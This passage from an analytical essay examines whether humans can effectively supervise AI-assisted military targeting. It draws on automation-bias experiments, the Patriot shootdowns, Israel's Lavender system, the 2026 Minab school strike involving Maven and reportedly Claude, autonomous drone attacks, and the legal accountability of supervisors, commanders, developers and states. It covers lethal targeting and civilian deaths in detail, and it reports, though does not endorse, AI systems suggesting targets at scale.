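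In the largest study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide from visible features, such as the shape of the tail, whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds, each person had ten rounds with a limit of seven or ten seconds. In most rounds, they received advice after answering and could then change their answer. The adviser was described as an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. The researchers randomised whether the advice was correct.

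People with the least AI background, measured by combining their knowledge, familiarity and experience, changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate was 25% among people with somewhat more background and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this to mean that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, and that people learn its limits as they gain more knowledge. Skill at the task also mattered, since people who got none of the practice rounds right switched more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% of the time for those who got them all right.

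The differences are modest, and switching isn't always a mistake, since a person who switches to a correct answer has used the advice well. Only 25 people answered both of the survey's questions about AI correctly, so the sample also included few real experts.

### Does military training help?

Kahn and colleagues repeated the aircraft task in May 2025 with 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. They focused on the easier trials, where a careful person could check the advice against a guide. The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of the easier AI trials, compared with 9.0% for the survey group. In the trials where the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% and 18.2% after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, and attitudes to and background in AI.

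This is the best evidence so far that military education might reduce automation bias, and it counts against the idea that officers will simply accept a targeting system's output. But it does not show that training caused the difference. The cadets were volunteers at one American academy, while the public came from nine countries and took the survey three years earlier, before chatbots were widespread. The analysis did not adjust for country or year. Once the researchers separated cadets from the public, neither AI background nor practice scores predicted the error, so it is unclear why the cadets made it less often.

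Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5%) as when it described the adviser as still in testing (4.6%). The "tested" advisers in the experiment were no more likely to be right, so this result is less comforting than Kahn and colleagues suggest. They see it as well-calibrated trust, which it would be in ordinary life. But operators will be assured that every weapon that passes the Pentagon's review has been tested, even if they are about to use it in conditions that the tests didn't cover.

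In Australian experiments by Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, AI-style labels did not significantly affect officer cadets' decisions about whether to shoot. The cadets watched short video clips of someone approaching a reconnaissance team. Some clips had a correct label, some a wrong one, and some none. After finding no significant effect among the first 54 cadets, the researchers suspected that the footage was too clear for anyone to need a label, so they darkened and blurred it for another 27. They again found no significant effect, but with so few cadets they could easily have missed a moderate one. In 45% of the responses about wrong labels in the blurred clips, cadets said that the label had affected their decision negatively.

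The cadets also made many mistakes on their own. In one series of clips, the study's statistical model estimated a 94% chance of a correct decision when a person in military clothing held a rifle, but only 32% when the same person held an oddly shaped camera. Correct labels did not reliably prevent this error. The cadets were very confident even when they were wrong, so asking operators how sure they are would be a poor way to find the cases that need a second look.

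These studies suggest that people defer most when they cannot examine the evidence themselves. Holbrook's participants, who could not check the evidence, usually deferred, while the West Point cadets, who could, mostly kept to their own judgments. A reviewer with independent imagery may therefore be more likely to catch a targeting system's mistakes than one who sees only the image the system selected.

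Working with a machine for a few months does not seem to make its advice more persuasive than a human's. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets worked for three months with either a robot or a human adviser, then faced a hypothetical choice between the lives of soldiers and civilians. About half changed their answer when advised to minimise total deaths, whether the advice came from the robot (49%) or the human (48%). When the adviser then recommended the opposite, 28 of those 30 cadets changed their answer again. The question was a moral one with no correct answer, so the study cannot show whether cadets would spot a wrong target. It does suggest that part of what we call automation bias is the influence any adviser has.

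### Rejecting a machine that is right

The opposite error is algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice even though it is more reliable than their own judgement. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgement instead.

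In the aircraft experiment, Kahn and colleagues classified 44.4% of the cadets' trials and 45.1% of the public's as algorithm aversion, far more than they classified as automation bias. These figures are probably too high, but if they are right, whatever protected the cadets from bad advice did not help them accept good advice. The researchers counted every trial in which the advice was correct and the person did not switch, and the number of trials they report is about what one would expect if they included people who already had the right answer. They acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

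Supervisors can also lose trust quickly. Many of the Australian cadets said they stopped trusting the labels after noticing one mistake. That protects them against a bad system, but it could lead them to ignore a good system's warning that, for example, there are children in a building.

Aversion can do harm even when the machine is proposing an attack. The reviewer in the example rejected 18 legitimate targets, and if some were rocket launchers about to fire at a town, people may die as a result. Davidovic therefore argues that whether a human makes a weapon safer is an empirical question, and that sometimes a human won't. She is right, but that doesn't justify removing the reviewer by default. Someone would first have to measure the system with and without the reviewer, in conditions close to those of its intended use.

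### From the laboratory to combat

None of these experiments closely resembles combat. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, and the Australian clips lasted about 20 seconds each, which some cadets found slow. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, recalls a 27-hour firefight in Afghanistan in 2009. Exhaustion and fear might make people rely more on a machine or, as on the Vincennes, reject its output.

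In other ways, the laboratory task is harder than the real one. A professional analyst may have colleagues to consult, several sources of information and far more than ten seconds. Analysts also know that the people in the picture are real, and even in a game, Holbrook's participants were less willing to reverse an identification of civilians than one of enemies.

The error rates are unrealistic too. In most of these experiments the advice was wrong about half the time, which gives people many chances to become suspicious. A targeting system that was wrong that often would probably not stay in use for long. Reviewers should be less suspicious of a system that is nearly always right, and its mistakes should be harder to spot. The experiments may therefore understate the danger in this respect.

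The simulations are therefore better evidence of what makes people defer than of how often they will. They give good grounds to worry about a reviewer who has no independent evidence, no feedback and very little time. But we cannot use them to estimate what share of wrong targets a trained analyst in a real headquarters would catch.

### How long it takes to check

One person would need 5.6 hours to review the 1,000 targets in the example at 20 seconds each, or 167 hours at ten minutes each. In 20 seconds, a reviewer can confirm that a picture roughly matches its label. Ten minutes might be enough to find an older photograph, check whether anyone has listed the building as a school, and ask a colleague.

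Both the number of targets and the shorter time are plausible. The Innovator quoted Mark Montgomery, a retired US admiral, as saying that the military was processing roughly a thousand potential targets a day. Some reports gave a review time of twenty seconds for Lavender, an Israeli targeting system, though Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong. At a hearing in Washington in September, critics warned that AI targeting may outpace people's ability to authenticate its results (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

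But about 21 people could do 167 hours of review in one eight-hour day. Kahn and colleagues report that an American army corps using the Maven targeting software needed just 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. Adding 21 reviewers would roughly double the smaller team and still leave it at about a fiftieth of the old size. A military that allows 20 seconds for each target in planned strikes on buildings is therefore usually choosing to do so. A launcher that will drive away in five minutes is a harder case, and an incoming missile leaves no time for this kind of review.

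More time helps a reviewer only if they can use it to get more information. A reviewer who gets ten minutes with the same cropped image and the same score will probably reach the same answer.

Senior officers, not the reviewer, usually decide how many targets each person handles and what other information that person can see. An officer who assigns one reviewer a thousand targets a day largely determines how many mistakes that reviewer can catch. Senior officers may also write procedures that make agreement with the machine the default, as happened before the Patriot missile shootdowns of 2003. Kahn and colleagues note that if an organisation uses such procedures to instruct staff to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the organisation and not with the operator's bias.

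## What happened when people supervised such systems in war?

Wartime cases can show how trained people behave when the threat is real and their own lives may depend on what they decide. They are harder to study than experiments because the armed forces involved hold most of the records. The best documented cases come from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen.

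### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot is a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Its radar tracks objects, and its software classifies them by features such as speed, height and flight path. In semi-automatic mode, the crew is in the loop because an operator has to order each shot. In automatic mode, the crew is on the loop because the system fires at certain threats unless an operator stops it.

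On 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery's crew believed they were under attack. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire, according to the inquiry summary that the British Ministry of Defence published in 2004. They fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

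The battery's crew had very little to check the classification against. The Tornado's identification transponder, which answers coded radio queries from friendly forces, had probably failed without the airmen knowing. The battery lacked the codes for a second type of query that might have identified the aircraft. Its main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the air picture that other units shared.

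The software's criteria were also too broad, because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just the ones Iraq might have had. The inquiry found that the crew's training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had concentrated on generic threats instead of false alarms. Even without better equipment, if the crew had held their fire a little longer, the Tornado would probably have changed course and the software would have reclassified it. But they had good reason to think that waiting could be fatal.

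In the second shootdown, on 2 April, Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet over central Iraq and killed its pilot, Nathan White. Paul Scharre describes what happened in his book *Army of None* (2018). After the Tornado's loss, Patriot units kept their launchers on standby as a precaution. Then a false ballistic missile track appeared on their screens, which interference between Patriot radars may have caused. To prepare for a possible shot, an officer ordered a battery to bring its launchers to "ready". But the battery was in automatic mode, so its missiles launched as soon as the launchers were ready.

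On this account, the crew of the first battery made a bad decision to fire, while nobody at the second battery decided to fire. The standby rule was a sensible safeguard, but it failed because the person who lifted it did not foresee what the machine would do next.

The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, found in a 2005 report that Patriot had performed well against Iraqi ballistic missiles, engaging all nine that threatened the areas it was defending. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same campaign, more than 4,000 for each of those missiles. If the software had misclassified one flight in 5,000 as a missile, it would have produced about eight false alarms, and a crew that trusted every alarm would have been wrong almost half the time.

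The board criticised the identification equipment, the poor sharing of information between units, and a largely automatic way of operating that was better suited to a heavy missile attack than to airspace full of friendly aircraft. It recommended giving operators more control, supported by new software, displays and training. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who spent years studying Patriot crews, argued in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the training mattered most. Crews practised set drills, which did not prepare them to judge when the system was wrong. Switching a battery to semi-automatic mode would do little to help a crew that had not learned to make that judgement.

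### Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

People still dispute the basic facts about Israel's targeting software. The most detailed account is Yuval Abraham's *'Lavender'* (2024), which the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 published with the Hebrew site Local Call. Abraham interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. By their account, it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war.

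A separate system, the Gospel, proposes buildings. Both are targeting decision-support systems, since people approved the strikes and aircrews carried them out.

According to the officers, intelligence staff checked a sample of several hundred of Lavender's targets by hand and found that about 90% were correct. About two weeks into the war, the army gave sweeping approval to use Lavender's lists. One officer said he then spent about 20 seconds on each target and considered himself little more than a "stamp of approval". The main check was whether the target was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks.

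That check could catch only one kind of mistake. The officers said Lavender sometimes marked police and civil defence workers, militants' relatives, people who shared a militant's name, and people who had acquired a militant's old phone. Many of them were men, so they would have passed the check. If the 10% error rate held for all 37,000 people, about 3,700 of them were not militants. This is not an estimate of wrongful deaths, because the army did not attack everyone on the list and the sample may not have been representative.

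Some of the harm the officers described would have happened even if every target had been correctly identified. Another program alerted the officers when a marked person entered the family home, and the army often bombed the person there. Sometimes the target had left by the time the bomb fell, and nobody had checked again. The officers also said that commanders allowed strikes on a single junior militant that were expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians. A reviewer who applied that rule correctly would still have approved strikes that killed whole families.

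The Israeli military denied most of this. It said that it did not use AI to identify militants or predict who was one, and that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it could attack. It said analysts had to examine each target independently and confirm that an attack would comply with international law and the military's own rules. It also denied having a policy of killing large numbers of civilians.

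The accounts may conflict partly because what people did differed from what the rules required. An army can require an independent examination and tired officers can still spend only 20 seconds on it, so the rule does not refute the officers' account. But six unnamed people cannot establish how long reviews took across a whole army, and Kahn and colleagues, who ran the West Point experiment, doubt the 20-second figure. A log of when each file was opened and approved could settle much of the argument, if the army kept one and let outsiders examine it.

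The military had been more open about the Gospel, saying on its website in November 2023 that the goal was a complete match between the machine's recommendation and a person's identification. That goal is reasonable if analysts reach their own conclusions first and the software learns to match them, but analysts who always agreed with the software would also produce a complete match.

### The school in Minab

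On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, identified at least 157 people who died, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. The local prosecutor's final count was 156 deaths.

The error began years before the strike. The school's land was once part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, but a wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images reported by Air Force Times. People briefed on the military's preliminary inquiry told The New York Times that the Defense Intelligence Agency, which helps develop American targets, still coded the building as a military target when it passed the information to Central Command, the headquarters running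 the war (*US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*, 2026).

Anyone reviewing the target would have seen a building labeled as military near a naval base. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* points out that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the label unless they compared old and new satellite photographs. Analysts can make such comparisons in great detail, but it is unclear whether anyone asked for one.

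The comparison would have revealed signs of a school. The school had its own entrance and a website, and a 2018 commercial image showed brightly painted walls and a football pitch. In September, a UN fact-finding mission called the school "clearly identifiable", although the State Department said it did not consider the mission's report credible.

One American analyst did notice changes at the site years before the strike, but recorded them in a system that did not connect to the one used for targeting, according to The Decoder, which cites the Los Angeles Times. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), citing a Bloomberg investigation, dates the note to 2019, seven years before the strike. So a human check worked in this case, but the result never reached the people choosing targets.

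### What Maven did and did not do

Central Command planned its strikes with the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* explains that Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. It can also suggest which unit should strike a target and with which weapon. Maven uses AI to label objects in images. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* notes that analysts remain responsible for validating the labels, though the software lets them do this quickly.

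Nobody has shown publicly that AI selected the school. The false label reportedly came from the Defense Intelligence Agency's data, and officials who spoke to The New York Times (2026) in March thought new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Reports differ on what Anthropic's Claude, which was embedded in Maven, did in the war. The Decoder cites earlier reports that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but helps intelligence officers identify points of interest.

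Later reporting suggests that AI played a less direct part. According to Bloomberg's sources, as Erfan recounts, Pentagon investigators found that overreliance on AI contributed to the strike, along with bad intelligence, old imagery and staff cuts. Some people at Central Command had expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent information about the site, and it did not. Erfan's headline goes too far, because investigators who find that people relied too much on software are criticising those people and their organisation at least as much as the software.

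Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, it added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. This suggests that the check some staff had been counting on was technically possible. It doesn't prove that the old version was defective, since companies often add safeguards after an accident.

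Other sources, however, say that warnings did appear. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) reports that three people told CNN that officials had bypassed repeated warnings to re-verify outdated intelligence, and that this contributed directly to the strike. Both accounts could be true if the targeting platform warned that the file was old but did not detect that the site had changed. If so, officials had a reason to check the site again but overrode the warning to save time.

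How long anyone spent reviewing the school is unknown. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Planners usually prepare fixed targets in advance, so this pace does not show how long each review took. But Bloomberg's sources said that staff had much less time than in past conflicts because an order for an extensive assault came in the last days of February. They also said that Maven had cut hours of work to minutes.

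A one-day delay to check the school would have done the operation little harm. The military had also cut Central Command's civilian-harm prevention team from ten people to one, according to the same investigation, and no civilian-harm official reviewed the site.

*Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof 2026) groups Minab with earlier American strikes on a hospital in Afghanistan in 2015 and on a misidentified family in Kabul in 2021. The comparison is a useful corrective, because armies were hitting the wrong buildings long before Maven, but it does not rule out a role for AI. Software that lets a headquarters process targets faster will also pass on old errors faster, unless the headquarters uses some of the time saved for checking.

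There is little evidence that the time saved has gone into protecting civilians. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) examined the early use of Maven in American strikes in Somalia and found no sign that it reduced civilian harm, which rose after its introduction. This does not show that Maven caused the rise, but it makes it harder to assume that AI targeting is safer until proven otherwise.

Most of these details come from unnamed officials, because the Pentagon had not released its investigation by mid-October. Investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April, according to a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent, and an official said the later delay was because failures going back years had to be examined. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), citing Bloomberg, says the report had been almost finished for months and Hegseth's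 advisers told staff it would not be published until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. The Associated Press (2026) described an "accountability vacuum" in which even the number of munitions that hit the school remained uncertain.

The unpublished report may show whether anyone opened the old file, saw a warning or asked for new imagery. Until it is published, the best-supported conclusion is that people approved a strike using a false label they had the means to correct, and that some of them expected software to correct it.

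### Drones that choose targets after release

At Minab, until the missiles were launched, anyone with the right information and enough authority could have removed the school from the target list. But a drone that chooses its target after release often does so when nobody can reach it.

Radio jamming is a large part of the reason. An ordinary attack drone uses one radio link to send its camera picture to the pilot and another to receive commands. A jammer transmits noise on the same frequencies, and the drone stops receiving commands if the noise drowns them out. Radio signals weaken roughly with the square of distance. If the pilot's transmitter is 10 kilometres from the drone and an equally powerful jammer is 500 metres from it, the jammer's signal arrives about 400 times stronger. The pilot is therefore most likely to lose control near a defended target.

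The pilot can sometimes still receive video after jamming has cut off control of the drone, because the pilot's receiver may be far from the jammer. The pilot could then watch a child walk into the drone's path and be unable to stop or redirect the drone.

A drone that loses contact with its pilot can turn back, land, crash or continue, depending on how people have programmed it. Programming every drone to abort would preserve human control, but the enemy could then defeat every attack with a jammer, which is the problem that armies adopted onboard autonomy to solve. A drone can instead trail a thin optical fibre back to its pilot. Jammers cannot affect the fibre, so the pilot keeps the video feed and the controls, although the spool adds weight and the fibre can snag or break.

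*AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes what was probably the first confirmed killing of people by autonomous drones. In 2024, ten Ukrainian drones attacked a field near Bakhmut and killed at least two combatants. The drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that AI had identified the targets. People had selected the area, and once they launched the drones, he said, "we know everything will be dead" there.

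No one has reported that anything went wrong near Bakhmut, and such a test is easier to defend on an empty battlefield than in most other places. But "everything" would include a medic, a soldier trying to surrender, or a farmer returning for his tools. Whoever chose the area had to be confident in advance that no such person would be there. The public account relies heavily on the drone's maker, who has an interest in showing that it works, and does not establish whether the software could have distinguished these people from legitimate targets.

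The second case was in July 2026, when Russia sent a drone that looked like a small model aeroplane into Zaporizhzhia to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station. Forensic analysis found that the drone had no link to an operator and steered itself with a commercially available Nvidia chip. It failed to clear a building and exploded near civilians who were sheltering, killing three.

The operators had selected a category of target and not a victim, as Castellanos-Jankiewicz stresses, but the drone does not seem to have mistaken the three people for propane tanks. It appears to have hit an obstacle on the way, which drones with human pilots also do. The case is good evidence that Russia sent an unsupervised weapon into a place where civilians were likely to be, and weaker evidence that the software picked the wrong target. A pilot with a working video feed might have steered over the building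 or turned away. The people who chose a petrol station as the target had already accepted much of the danger to civilians.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz also argues that in jammed missions nobody can verify what a drone saw or targeted, even afterwards. This is often a serious problem, but Zaporizhzhia is a partial exception. Investigators learned a good deal about how that drone worked, and a second drone filmed the attack on Borysivka after the first had lost contact. Even when a lost radio link prevents the supervisor from intervening, a drone could also store its own images, though an explosion may destroy them.

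### Stanislav Petrov's false alarm

People sometimes stop a machine's error. On the night of 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was the duty officer at a centre outside Moscow that used satellites to watch for an American nuclear attack. The computer reported a missile launch from the United States, then four more, and rated the warning as highly reliable. Petrov told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. The satellites had probably mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for missile exhaust.

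Petrov later gave several reasons for his decision. He expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, not five. The system was new, and he did not fully trust it. He told the BBC in 2013 that staff who watched for missiles by other means had seen none, although the protocol required him to rely on the computer's readings. Ground radars, which would have picked up real missiles some minutes later, detected none.

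Petrov was also an engineer who knew the warning system well, which was unusual for the job. He thought that colleagues with purely military training might have passed the alarm on, as their orders required. His expertise gave him specific reasons to doubt the system, whereas the Patriot crew's training had encouraged them to trust theirs.

Petrov's situation was more forgiving than the Patriot crew's in one respect. If he was wrong, the radars would soon show it, and his superiors might still have a few minutes to respond, whereas the crew believed that a missile was about to hit them. He also had more than one source of information and a telephone line to people who would listen.

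Petrov's judgment may have prevented a nuclear war, but the evidence does not prove that it did. He could not launch missiles himself, and the leaders above him might also have doubted an attack with only five missiles or waited for radar confirmation. He later admitted that he had never been certain the alarm was false. An officer with the same instincts could one day dismiss a real warning. Petrov's superiors reprimanded him for failing to fill in the log.

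### Which conditions were missing

The table applies the five conditions for effective supervision to the people best placed to intervene in each case.

| Case | Independent information | Time | Competence | Authority to refuse | Means to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | Almost none | About a minute | Little training on false alarms | Yes | Yes, by not firing |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Very little | Very short | Officer did not foresee the automatic launch | Yes | Lost once the launchers were ready |
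| Lavender, as +972 described it | Available, but barely used | About 20 seconds | Unclear | Unclear | Yes |
| Minab, 2026 | Available, but not in the target data | Unknown, reportedly minutes | Unclear, with few civilian-harm staff left | Unclear | Yes, until launch |
| Zaporizhzhia, 2026 | None after release | None after release | Irrelevant after release | Irrelevant after release | No |
| Petrov, 1983 | Yes | A few minutes | High | Yes, despite the protocol | Yes, by reporting a malfunction |

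The table omits Bakhmut because nobody has reported a wrongful killing there, but supervisors in Bakhmut apparently had no more control after launch than those in Zaporizhzhia.

Missing information is the most common failure. The Patriot crew could not get the information they needed in time, and better communications equipment might have saved the Tornado. At Minab, anyone with a satellite photograph could have found the information, and one analyst had written it down. Avoiding that failure required a working link between two databases and a rule that someone must check old targets before a strike.

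People could have prevented many of these deaths without a stop button. The Tornado's attackers could have held their fire, Israeli officers could have rejected a name, and Central Command could have removed the school from its list. Only the drone in Zaporizhzhia and, at the last moment, the battery that shot down the Hornet were clearly impossible for anyone to stop. The Senate's draft requirement that operators be able to terminate an attack would address a real danger, but not the one that killed the most people in these cases.

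Authority is the hardest condition to judge from outside. No public account describes a junior analyst who tried to delay the Minab strike and failed. But if senior officials did bypass the warnings to save time, an analyst who wanted another day to check the building would have had to persuade those same officials to wait.

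## Who can be punished when a supervised weapon kills the wrong people?

Suppose an army sends out drones to hunt for rocket launchers. When a drone's software detects one, it shows the image to a sergeant, and the drone attacks after 15 seconds unless she presses a button to stop it. She is watching four drones at once. The software mistakes a farm lorry loaded with irrigation pipes for a launcher. The sergeant glances at the image, sees a row of tubes on a lorry and lets the countdown run. The drone kills the driver and five of his relatives.

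Several other people had made the mistaken attack more likely. The major in command had assigned four drones to each supervisor, and had learned a week earlier that one of the drones had nearly attacked a similar lorry. An engineer at the manufacturer had seen tests in which the software confused pipes with launch tubes. An official at the defence ministry had approved the purchase without asking for tests on farmland. All of them might deserve some blame, but it would be hard to convict any of them in a criminal court.

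### The supervisor

Intentionally attacking civilians is a war crime. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC), prosecutors must generally prove that the accused acted with intent and knowledge. The sergeant meant the drone to hit a launcher and believed that it would. Heller, a law professor who advises the court's prosecutor on war crimes, writes in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* that an honest mistake like this rules out a conviction even if it was grossly negligent. He gives the example of a soldier who attacks a Red Cross ambulance because he mistakes it for a tank.

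If the sergeant had recognised a family in the lorry and let the countdown run in order to kill them, she would have committed a war crime. The case is harder if she only suspected that the tubes might be pipes and took the chance. Lawyers call this recklessness. Heller notes that it is sometimes enough for a conviction under customary international law, the unwritten rules that states accept as binding, but the ICC's statute requires more. A national court might therefore be able to convict her when the ICC could not.

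The sergeant's inaction also matters, because criminal law more often punishes people for what they do than for what they fail to do. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, expects war crimes law to shift towards omissions, such as a failure to supervise, because supervision is increasingly the only part of an attack left to people. The law on this is unsettled. Bo cites the scholar Paola Gaeta, who thinks it is unclear whether an attack caused by a system's failure even counts as the act of the person using it.

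Proof would be difficult too. A log could show that the image was on the sergeant's screen for 15 seconds and that she didn't press the button, but not whether she looked at it properly or was busy with another drone, let alone what she believed.

### The commander

The major would be guilty of a crime of his own if he had sent out the drones knowing that they would kill civilians. One near miss makes it harder for him to claim he didn't know, though it doesn't prove that he did. Heller argues that someone who keeps using a weapon after seeing it behave unpredictably can hardly claim to be surprised when it does so again.

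Prosecutors could also turn to command responsibility, a commander's criminal liability for failing to prevent or punish subordinates' crimes. This looks more promising because the mental test is lower. Under the ICC's statute, a military commander meets this test if they should have known about the crimes, which is a form of negligence. A civilian superior must have known about them or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them.

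But there has to be a crime for the commander to prevent or punish. If the sergeant made an honest mistake, she did not commit one, and nearly all scholars agree that the drone cannot commit one either, because a weapon has no guilty mind. In that case, the major cannot be convicted just because he negligently gave her too many screens.

Command responsibility works better when somebody did commit a crime but investigators cannot work out who. In the case of Naser Orić, a commander in the Bosnian war, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that prosecutors need not name the perpetrators if they can show that the perpetrators belonged to a group under the commander's control. As Heller points out, this weakens the common objection that autonomous weapons involve too many people for anyone to be held responsible.

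Some lawyers want to extend command responsibility to autonomous weapons. Dickinson (2018), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, describes an argument by the legal scholar Jens Ohlin, who traces the doctrine to the trials of Nazi leaders who did harm through a bureaucracy. Ohlin bases responsibility on the commander's control over the organisation rather than each subordinate's state of mind, and he considers an autonomous weapon similar to a bureaucracy in this respect. Dickinson objects that commanders often lack effective control over complex weapons, citing the Patriot shootdowns as an example. Both have a point about the major, who fully controlled how many drones each sergeant watched but had no control over how the software interpreted a row of pipes.

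The duty to take precautions fits his conduct better. The law of war requires people who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. Allowing 15 seconds and a quarter of someone's attention for this check, a week after a warning, probably breaches that duty if the army could have spared more staff. But failing to take precautions is not in itself a war crime under the ICC's statute. Castellanos-Jankiewicz makes a similar point about drones that lose contact with their operators. An attack by such a drone may violate the duty to verify targets, but a commander is unlikely to be prosecuted for a killing that nobody could foresee.

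### The developer and the official who bought the weapon

The engineer knew more about the flaw than anyone who used the drone. Heller thinks such knowledge can make someone criminally liable. In his example, an autonomous weapon mistakes police uniforms for military ones and kills a group of policemen. The officer who activated the weapon did not know that it could not tell the uniforms apart, but the programmer who tested it did. Heller concludes that a court could convict the programmer of aiding and abetting a war crime.

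But it is not clear whose crime the programmer aided. Dickinson reports that two other scholars, Heather Roff and Rebecca Crootof, think doctrines of this kind assume at least one person had the intent a war crime requires. The officer in the example had no such intent. The ICC's statute also requires someone who aids a crime to act for the purpose of facilitating it, and the engineer who saw the pipe tests may have wanted only to meet a delivery date. A court could try to treat the engineer as the main perpetrator, but knowing that software sometimes makes a certain mistake is very different from intending to kill civilians.

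The family could sue the manufacturer instead. Civil claims usually require only negligence, and sometimes only a defective product, so the engineer's test results could be enough to win. But the family would first need to obtain the results, which the company might treat as a trade secret or the army might classify. Contractors may also claim immunity in domestic courts, as Dickinson notes. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) warns of legal obstacles to holding programmers and developers responsible under civil law.

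The UN talks may not change this. The draft text that governments considered in November assigns no responsibility to the companies that build these weapons, according to Castellanos-Jankiewicz.

The procurement official is the least likely to face a criminal court. He may have approved the weapon years before the attack, based on a summary of the tests. Bo thinks it is still unclear when people who review new weapons could be criminally responsible for what the weapons do. Yet the official had a better chance of preventing the deaths than the sergeant did. He might have exposed the flaw before the army bought any drones by asking for a week of trials on farmland. A parliamentary committee could question him about that, and the ministry could dismiss him, without having to prove that he intended harm.

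### The state

The state is, in principle, the easiest party to hold liable. It is responsible for its armed forces' violations of the law of war, generally without proof that a particular soldier had a guilty mind. Its best defence would be that its forces took every feasible precaution and made a reasonable mistake, and so broke no rule. The near miss a week earlier would make this harder to argue.

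The main obstacle is finding a court. The International Court of Justice has limited jurisdiction, and Dickinson points out that only states can bring cases there and that they are often reluctant to do so. The lorry driver's surviving relatives could not bring a case there themselves, and if they sued in the courts of the country that killed their family, the government might be immune.

Crootof proposes a system of "war torts", modelled on the civil law of accidents, under which states would be liable for serious violations by their autonomous weapons even if no individual acted intentionally or recklessly. She argues that states are better placed than soldiers to pay compensation and to fix the problem. Dickinson doubts that the new label would add much, because states are already responsible for such violations. The proposal would help most if it also gave victims' families somewhere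 to bring a claim. Even then, taxpayers would pay any judgment, and the people who made the decisions could keep their jobs.

### Military discipline

Armies can punish carelessness that falls short of a crime. Dickinson considers this the most neglected form of accountability for autonomous weapons, and illustrates it with the American attack in October 2015 on a hospital run by the charity Médecins Sans Frontières in Kunduz, Afghanistan. A gunship destroyed the hospital's main building and killed 42 people.

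The military's investigators found a long series of errors. The hospital was on a list of places American forces were not allowed to attack, but the aircraft had taken off early, before its crew received the list. The video link to senior commanders failed. Ground forces who couldn't see the building confirmed it as the target. Officers at headquarters had both the list and the building's coordinates but did not notice that they matched.

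The investigation concluded that some personnel had violated the law of war but had not committed war crimes, so no one faced a criminal trial. Sixteen people, including a general, received penalties ranging from removal from command to letters of reprimand and retraining. The defence secretary also ordered reviews of training and of the rules on using force.

The same approach could apply to most of the military people involved in the lorry strike. The major could lose his command for ignoring a warning, even though no court could convict him. Treaty law gives some support for requiring this. Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, commanders must prevent and report all breaches of those treaties, not just war crimes, and take disciplinary action where appropriate. The United States has not joined the protocol, though Dickinson argues that many of its provisions bind all states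 as customary law.

The weakness is that armies investigate themselves. The general who commanded American forces in Afghanistan appointed the chief investigator for Kunduz and then largely approved the report. Some human rights organisations thought war crimes had occurred and prosecutors should have taken over. A letter of reprimand is also a mild consequence for helping to kill 42 people, even by accident. But Kunduz shows that when many people share in an error, some of them can still face consequences.

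### Sparrow's argument for a responsibility gap
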